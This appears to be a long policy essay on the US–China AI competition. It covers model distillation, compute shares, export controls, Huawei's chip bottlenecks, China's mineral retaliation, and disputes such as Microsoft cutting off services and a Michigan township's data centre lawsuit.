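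DeepSeek's experiments are some of the clearest evidence of the effect. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Labs also collect such data from competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

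IFP estimated from DeepSeek's results that distillation saves Chinese labs about 6.5 months, half the lead it expected from compute alone. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese labs can distil from one another's models, which spreads what one lab has learned to others, and that distillation frees their own chips for other work.

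ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following closely is somewhat larger, and prefers to call it "drafting", after racing cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training problems and datasets for much less than the first buyer paid. Ideas also spread as researchers talk, publish and change jobs, and spies may steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

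Others think that distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows, which a follower must still do with its own compute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed and hard to know from outside. I.F.P.'s figure also rests on rather little evidence, since a small model's improvement at mathematics is only a limited guide to how much a leading lab gains overall.

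American labs have started to make distillation harder. They hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that collect it, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the data taken has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent. But some of the models' output will be difficult to hide. When a model writes software, its commands mostly run on the customer's computer, where the customer can record them and train on them.

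If distillation is worth half a year, as IFP estimates, these measures should make Chinese models fall noticeably further behind in 2027. A wider gap would not clearly confirm the estimate, though, because the United States also restricted remote access to chips within weeks of the crackdown. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests how to tell the two causes apart. Losing distilled data should first delay the smaller updates between major releases, while losing compute should delay the large training runs behind the major releases.

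Learning from the leader's models also has a limit. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade the company's AI division to distil from other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one of the reasons was that copying Claude could close the gap but made it difficult to get ahead. Copying also ties the follower's speed to the leader's. In a hypothetical from ChinaTalk, American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, since the measured gap reflects both.

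### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight releases help followers more than distillation does, because followers get the whole model without a training run. But most people who download the best open models cannot run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more accelerators for running it. Tom's Hardware reports that on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model of any size scored 10 points above the best that fits on one server and 23 points above the best that fits on one GPU.

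### Compute for experiments

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

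That is fairly little compute for a large company. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could supply it in about a month. CSIS judged that China already had access to enough chips to match American training runs of about that size. The American executive order of 2023 would have required a report at the same level, so most of these models would have been exempt.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if labs use most of their research compute to find better methods rather than to train the final model. A lab tries many ideas at small scale, drops most of them and tests the rest on larger models. A lab with 16 times the compute can test far more ideas without making its final training runs any larger. This would explain why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025)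 says that export controls have trouble affecting individual training runs but work better on a country's AI industry as a whole.

How much the extra experiments help depends on whether researchers can make up for missing chips. If good researchers can choose experiments so well that they need only a few, compute and research labour are substitutes, and a lab with little hardware can keep up by having many good researchers. If every idea needs a large test, they are complements, and extra researchers will have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, the two were substitutes. In a second version, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading models, they were complements. With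 so little data, the answer depends heavily on how the model is set up.

AI systems that do research make the shortage worse for a lab with few chips because, unlike human researchers, they run on the same accelerators as the experiments. A lab with more chips can run more of both, while a lab with fewer has to choose between them. Parrack (2026) argues on these grounds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, will increasingly become an advantage in speed.

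### The same model and ten times the copies

Suppose two organisations have downloaded the same open-weight model, so neither has a lead in quality. The larger one has a million H100-equivalents and the smaller one has 100,000. If each running installation of the model needs 64 H100-equivalents, the larger organisation can run about 15,600 installations and the smaller about 1,560. If each installation can do the work of 50 AI workers at once, the larger organisation has about 780,000 workers and the smaller 78,000. Nobody knows how many workers an installation is really equivalent to, but the ratio between the two organisations is ten to one whatever the number.

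For work that divides neatly, such as checking millions of lines of software for security flaws, the larger organisation finishes in one day what takes the smaller one ten. The advantage is smaller when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take the smaller organisation 100 days, 20 of them on steps that must be done one after another. The larger organisation still needs those 20 days, but it does the other 80 days' work in 8, so it finishes in 28. Ten times the labour makes it about 3.6 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than five times as fast.

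More copies also do not help much with a problem the model cannot solve, because they tend to fail in the same way. But the larger organisation can use a tenth of its chips to match everything its rival does, and the rest for research, for business or to run more workers than the rival can watch.

The smaller organisation could catch up by finding a way to run the model with a tenth of the compute, but it would have to keep the method secret. Otherwise the larger one would adopt it and be ten times ahead again. A lead in models lasts for months because better methods spread, but a lead in the number of copies lasts as long as the difference in hardware.

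Parrack expects America to use its extra AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. But those workers are no use until the owner of the compute has equipment and customers, and factories and armies take much longer to change than software. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical things than about reaching human-level AI first. Astral Codex Ten describes this strategy as one in which a weaker AI that already controls robots, drones and factories beats a stronger one that answers questions in a data centre.

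### How fast a fixed stock loses share

A lead in hardware lasts only if the owner keeps buying. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's installed capacity grows at the same rate and the five companies that hold 71 per cent of it stop buying, their share would fall to about 28 per cent (71 ÷ 2.5) after one year.

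| Years since last purchase | Share if world capacity grows 2.5 times a year | Share if it grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% |

Installed capacity can grow faster than sales for a while. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so the stock of older chips is small compared with what companies now buy each year. If sales had always grown sixfold a year and that growth then slowed to 2.5 times, capacity would grow about 3.1 times in the first year after the change, 2.7 in the second and 2.6 in the third. Epoch AI's figures are similar, with world compute roughly tripling in 2025 and arithmetic capacity growing 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The 28 per cent is therefore about right, or slightly too high, for a company that stopped buying recently.

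The calculation also ignores chips that wear out or become obsolete. If developers use a chip for leading training runs for about four years, this omission makes little difference to the world total, because at 2.5-fold annual growth the chips sold more than four years ago are under 3 per cent of all chips ever sold. It affects the owner who stopped buying only at the end of those four years, when its share has already fallen to about 2 per cent.

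Old chips stay useful for a long time. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and by the end of 2025 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue because buyers had moved to the newer B300, The Decoder reports. But Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site that opened in 2024 with H100s. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argued against selling China the H100 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and said they would add to the country's supply of advanced compute. An owner who stops buying falls behind mainly because others add new chips, long before its own become worthless.

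An owner's share of the capacity to run AI agents would fall faster, because that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. An owner who started the year with 71 per cent and bought nothing more would have ended it with about 15 per cent.

The five companies are unlikely to all stop buying at the same time, and suppliers could not easily replace them if they did. Nvidia gets about half its data centre revenue from four or five customers, so growth in total compute would probably slow sharply and the five would keep more of their share. The calculation fits a single company better. If Google stopped buying while everyone else carried on, its share would fall from about 25 per cent to 10 per cent in one year and 4 per cent in two.

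To keep their 71 per cent share, the five have to buy 71 per cent of each year's new chips, or one and a half times everything they already own. If they bought half that amount, their share would fall to about 50 per cent after a year. American buyers as a group have so far increased their share. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

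An owner whose share of compute falls still has the same machines, which can do as much work as before, and more as methods improve. That may be enough to run a business or answer a city's emergency calls. It would not be enough to resist a government, because that depends on how much compute the government has.

### What the November 2026 rule buys

ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would cause about half a year's delay by the end of 2028 if it stops half of the compute that Chinese firms rent. This delay is measured in months of compute, not months of capability. The estimate counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since leading training runs need large clusters.

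The effect on models should be much smaller. IFP expects China's compute to grow about 1.9 times between 2026 and 2027. At that rate, a half-year delay would reduce China's compute by a factor of about 1.4, which is under half a doubling. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling, the American lead in models would grow by about a month and a half. Even a rule that stopped all the rented compute would add only two or three months by the same calculation. ChinaTalk itself expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute because followers can distil leading models.

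For some companies the loss will be far greater than this average. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority for Chinese ones, whereas DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) have no other business to fund them and must keep releasing models to raise money. Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

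Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months if the crackdown on distillation works. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that if America and its allies acted against both export control evasion and distillation, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would gain from such a policy because it competes with the labs that would be restricted, but 12 months is close to the 13 that IFP would expect from today's difference in compute if labs could not copy one another. A 24-month lead would require a much larger difference in hardware, or American labs would have to keep their discoveries secret much better than they have so far.

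## How countries cut off from chips respond: domestic production and mineral controls

A lead of 12 to 24 months depends on the trailing country still needing foreign hardware. China is trying to end that need by building its own chip industry. Its government has also retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers depend on. Before the United States first restricted AI chip exports, scholars of trade and power had already explained why countries respond in these ways.

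### From trade to chokepoints

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He wanted to explain how Germany gained so much influence over south-eastern Europe in the 1930s, before its armies arrived. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only 1 or 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Both countries gained from the trade, but Bulgaria would have suffered far more if it had stopped, so Germany could win concessions without having to threaten anybody. In Hirschman's account, this influence depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how hard it would find it to trade with someone else. (He used an early form of the HHI in the same book to measure how far a country relied on a few trading partners.)

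The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Payments, data and parts pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate). Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

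American chip controls work mostly by cutting off access (the chokepoint effect). They also give the United States some information (the panopticon effect), because exporters must find out who uses a foreign data centre, but this monitoring barely reaches into China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quotes a letter from members of Congress saying that an American official who wants to check on a chipmaking machine there needs Chinese permission, may wait months for it, and is then escorted by security personnel during the visit.

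A chokepoint works only on a country that has no alternative, and using it gives that country a reason to find one. Farrell and Newman expected targets to leave the networks that made them vulnerable, or to reshape them. Before the export controls of October 2022, Chinese chip factories had little reason to buy Chinese machines that were worse than Dutch or American ones. American Affairs, a policy journal, argues that the controls "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts to sell to those factories, and predicts that by 2028 new Chinese factories could run with half their tools made in China. The Chinese government already wanted industrial self-sufficiency. In 2015, seven years before the controls, it had announced its "Made in China 2025" plan to achieve it.

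China has a reason to build a substitute, but how quickly it can do so depends on some very difficult engineering.

### What Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. This year's flagship, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

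Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Using Epoch AI's figures for each type of chip, we can calculate how much Huawei would produce without foreign memory.

| What counts as Huawei's 2026 output | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 23 million |
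|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Chips with Chinese memory of any kind | 990,000 | about 500,000 | about 2% |
| Chips with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |

The middle row assumes that the slower memory in 750,000 of the chips is Chinese, which is likely. It roughly matches IFP's forecast that China would reach 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026.

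Forecasters have predicted China's share of AI computing power better than the number of chips it makes. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI later settled on 800,000. Writing for CFR, Chris McGuire had already tested an assumption of 800,000, which he considered very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. He calculated that even this many chips would give Huawei computing power equal to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was growing so fast.

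Huawei also plans to release its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Successors are due in 2028 and 2029, each about twice as powerful as the chip before it. On paper, a chip twice as powerful as the 950 would roughly match Nvidia's H200, so China could have a chip of that class most of a year earlier than IFP expected. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip, measured in 4-bit arithmetic, to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times over the next year.

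Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack at full speed. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but warns that data crossing such a large system can get stuck in shared parts of the network. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argues that a company that makes few chips cannot fill many giant systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

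### Three bottlenecks: dies, memory and machines

SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its finest circuits with older deep ultraviolet light. To get features smaller than the light would normally allow, it exposes the same layer several times with different patterns. This is slow and gives defects more chances to appear. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, while comparable chips at TSMC take about three.

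Defects matter most for large chips, because the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work. At the same rate of defects, an 800-square-millimetre die would work only 12 per cent of the time:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12.

Huawei's 2025 chip had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC had made many of them for Sophgo, a Chinese firm that passed them on to Huawei. The 950 relies more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. By the same formula, 35 per cent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18 per cent of the larger ones. Without access to TSMC, Huawei probably gave up speed to get more working chips.

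Die production is not the tightest limit, however. In September 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of them.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker produces it in volume yet, and that Huawei ships its own without saying who makes it. According to Reuters, the shortage has pushed the price of an Ascend 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), compared with the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed. At the higher price, Nvidia's B300 provides about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's chip.

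Epoch AI compares Nvidia's total compute output with Huawei's, supposing that Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 times as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. But Nvidia's chips will also have improved, giving 9 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's, so Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

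AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* is more optimistic about CXMT. Its best guess is that Chinese makers can produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips like the H100. It also notes that CXMT's factories use equipment from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chinese memory production therefore still depends partly on the United States and Japan.

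Chinese lithography is further behind. Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, is making the country's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The company plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the machines need more testing. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it has yet to make a working chip. In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source that produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production.

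### The case for a faster catch-up

The consultancy Futurum forecasts in *Escape Velocity* that China will be self-sufficient in AI chips by 2027 or 2028. This optimism had some support in mid-2025, when Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. But that Chinese chip used large dies made by TSMC. The gap has since widened, though partly because the comparison now uses 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

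Optimists can more plausibly argue that chips should be compared by how quickly they read their memory, since answering requests often depends more on this than on arithmetic speed. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of all those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei's software could also improve as Chinese labs find faults in its programming tools and help to fix them. It has a long way to go, since Huawei once sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascends and they could not complete a run.

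Huawei's most ambitious plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of circuits on another to fit more transistors in the same area without finer printing. It could eventually make the lack of EUV much less important. Huawei says a folded phone chip is 54 per cent denser, and it aims to match the density of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031. The first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030. Stacking large dies is far harder than stacking small ones, because both dies in a stack have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in the example above, about 1 per cent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

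Even with a generous assumption about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That is a small share of the world's supply, but about three or four times the total compute IFP estimates China had in October 2026. Adding that much each year would leave China behind but not cut off from compute.

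### Minerals in return

While its chip industry was growing, China also used its control over mineral supplies as leverage. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, which most observers saw as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths, some of them essential for strong magnets. Three months later the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the negotiations over rare earths, so the mineral controls had apparently helped China regain access to some chips.

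In October, soon after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese material, much as the United States does with chips made using American technology. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule and cut a tariff. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium, and agreed to buy American soybeans.

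| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences and a ban on military buyers remain |
| China: licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| China: wider rare earth controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US: chip licences and limits on remote access | In force |
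| US: blacklist extended to subsidiaries (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

As the table shows, neither government gave up much that it had relied on before the autumn of 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that China never suspended the April licences, which cover the elements that matter most for magnets. These licences also help the Chinese government monitor where the material goes, because exporters have to tell it who will use the material.

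The truce has lasted through a series of short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China renewed its suspension of the October controls for two months. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports American complaints that China has delivered fewer minerals than it promised. The United States introduced its remote-access rule on 19 November. On 24 November China announced that it would also keep the gallium ban on hold, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day Washington said it planned a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. So far China has not used minerals to retaliate for the remote-access rule, perhaps because Xi was due to visit Miami in December for the G20 summit.

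China's mineral controls produced limited concessions within months, while its chip industry will need years to replace what American controls cut off. The mineral controls helped Chinese companies regain access to the H20 and stopped the subsidiary rule, but they did not win access to Blackwell chips or prevent new restrictions a year later.

China's mineral controls also give other countries a reason to develop supplies elsewhere. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects it if Chinese producers cut their prices. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and recover gallium, whereas only ASML knows how to make commercial EUV machines. China's mineral controls are therefore probably easier to escape than American chip controls, if governments are willing to fund alternative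 suppliers for several years.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply. This is the kind of uneven dependence Hirschman described. For minerals, the United States is the more dependent of the two.

### The countries in between

Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate the steps in chipmaking that have the fewest suppliers. Their governments share power over these steps with the United States, although Farrell and Newman's reasoning implies that the four should hold it because they have legal authority over those companies. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego and TSMC's factories use American equipment, so the United States can apply its own export rules to both. All four countries also depend on the United States for military protection.

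In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls this the model for successful controls and says it is why China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Limits on the less advanced DUV machines were weaker, and China bought so many that its share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, by the committee's figures. ASML is the Netherlands' largest technology company, so its dependence on Chinese customers gives the Dutch government a reason to resist further controls.

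In late September 2025, Dutch ministers took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. Court papers showed that American officials had earlier said the company would have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the blacklist. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended their order.

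Japan has also tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), but they do not match the American ones. Epoch AI finds that the United States controls Lam Research's machines for one step in stacking chips, while Tokyo Electron's remain uncontrolled. Most machines for bonding one die to another, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding, are also uncontrolled. At Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one kind of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

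American toolmakers dislike losing orders to allied competitors. The MATCH Act, a bill that the House committee supports, would have the US government ask allies to adopt matching restrictions and impose them through American rules if the allies refused. The allies' consent would then matter less, since the US government could act without it.

South Korea's chipmakers are exposed to both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix made the memory that Huawei stockpiled, and American rules now stop them selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Both also own large factories in China that need American permission to bring in new equipment. Taiwan is even more constrained, because China claims the island and the United States is its main supplier of weapons. After researchers found TSMC's dies inside Huawei's chips, the United States threatened TSMC with a penalty of up to $1 billion,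 although the company and the factories are Taiwanese.

### Delay or acceleration

People who say that the controls sped up China's chip industry and people who say that they held it back are often measuring different things. Chinese toolmakers and Huawei have more customers than they would otherwise have had. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* says that American controls helped Huawei emerge as a prominent supplier, with more than 370 customers for its linked systems. But the industry is growing from a small base, and for now Chinese companies have less compute than if they could buy whatever chips they wanted. Huawei's output can nearly double in a year, as it is doing now, while its gap with Nvidia stays about the same.

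China is furthest behind in EUV lithography, where the ban was earliest and most complete, and less far behind in DUV, where it could buy and study foreign machines for years. This pattern is only suggestive evidence that strict controls delay a rival, because EUV machines are also the hardest to build and China would probably have been furthest behind in them anyway.

A common argument for acceleration is that China came to dominate electric cars and solar panels despite starting late. In ChinaTalk's discussion with McGuire, the host, Jordan Schneider, answered that Western companies had neglected those industries, whereas investors worldwide are investing heavily in Nvidia and TSMC. China has to catch up with a leader that is advancing quickly. This answer is good for the next few years, but it depends on that investment continuing.

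Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how far ahead people are looking. Those who expect the most important advances in AI before 2030 care that China has few chips until then, and mind less if it has its own supply chain in 2035. Those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, worry more about creating a permanent competitor. Interests also matter. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek designed its models around Huawei's chips (Feng, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models would be*). Huang would like to sell DeepSeek the chips, but his argument is plausible. It resembles Hirschman's account of how Germany gained influence over Bulgaria by trading with it.

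However, selling chips to China to keep it dependent gives it more computing power. In March 2026 IFP estimated that the American rule allowing H200 sales could give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. Restoring the dependence also works only if Beijing is willing to buy, and Brookings observed that by the time Washington offered the H200, Beijing no longer wanted it.

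## Disputes between compute companies and public authorities, and who prevailed

American companies that own or rent large amounts of compute have more ways to resist Washington than the Chinese companies it cut off from chips. They can sue, lobby, fund election campaigns and build in another state, so a government may have to fight for what it wants from them. Several such disputes since 2025 are well documented. Nobody in them used machines to resist a court, so they test the enforcement version of the thesis only indirectly, but they help explain who gives way today and why.

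### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services the agency used, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

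This was a matter of contract law. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told employees that Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. The Israeli defence ministry could have disputed the decision under its contract or taken its data elsewhere. The unit involved, Unit 8200, had apparently already moved the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's finding that the unit took the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions.

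Microsoft got its way over how its own servers were used, but whether it stopped the surveillance is much less clear. It also kept working for Israel on cybersecurity, so the decision hurt both sides less than a complete break would have.

The case also shows that an owner may know little about its customers, and that if it learns about a forbidden use from a newspaper, it can enforce its terms only after the fact. Microsoft does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers worked from the company's own financial records, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

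### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that provide services to a sanctioned person risk criminal prosecution. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

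Microsoft disputed the wider conclusion that it had cut off the court. It said it had never suspended services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. The two versions are compatible if only Khan's account was closed, but Microsoft's wording does not make clear who closed it, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to tell.

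If Microsoft did close the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, it was obeying the US government, and the power came from American sanctions law. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the common claim that a technology company can silence an international court. The difference may not matter much to the court, since either way someone in another country could decide whether its prosecutor had email. The court responded as Hirschman would have predicted, by looking for another supplier. In October 2025 it confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

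### A township votes no

The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people. The plan called for three data halls of roughly 540,000 square feet each. The 575-acre site was zoned for agriculture, and Saline Summit's *Saline Township Rejects Proposed Data Center Project* reported that the township board refused to rezone it.

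Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning". Michigan law bars a township from completely excluding a type of land use when there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it. One board member who wanted to fight the case said the township's lawyers had described it as hard to win. After a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4 to 1 to settle, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

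The settlement became a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge enters as a court order, on 15 October 2025. Planet Detroit (2025) lists payments of $8 million for area fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. The agreement also obliged the township to approve a certificate containing a tax break. Oracle had first asked for half off its property taxes for 12 years, on a valuation of $43 billion, though the break that the board approved in July 2026 was smaller, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The $14 million in payments comes to about 0.03 per cent of that valuation. (In January the press had called this a $7 billion project, and in May Fortune's *A small town voted against a $16 billion AI data center* (2026) gave the higher figure in its title. The largest number may include the chips.)

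Residents tried to reopen the decision, but the consent judgment mostly blocked them. In January 2026 the board rezoned the land to industrial, which opponents could have challenged in a referendum, but it reversed the rezoning about two weeks later, leaving nothing to vote on. The township's attorney, David Landry, said that a court cannot order a township to zone in a particular way, but that construction could still go ahead under the consent judgment, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported. A judge refused to let a neighbour, Kathryn Haushalter, join the original case. She argued that the township had broken Michigan's open meetings law by not voting in public to settle, and she and other residents filed a separate suit, according to Planet Detroit.

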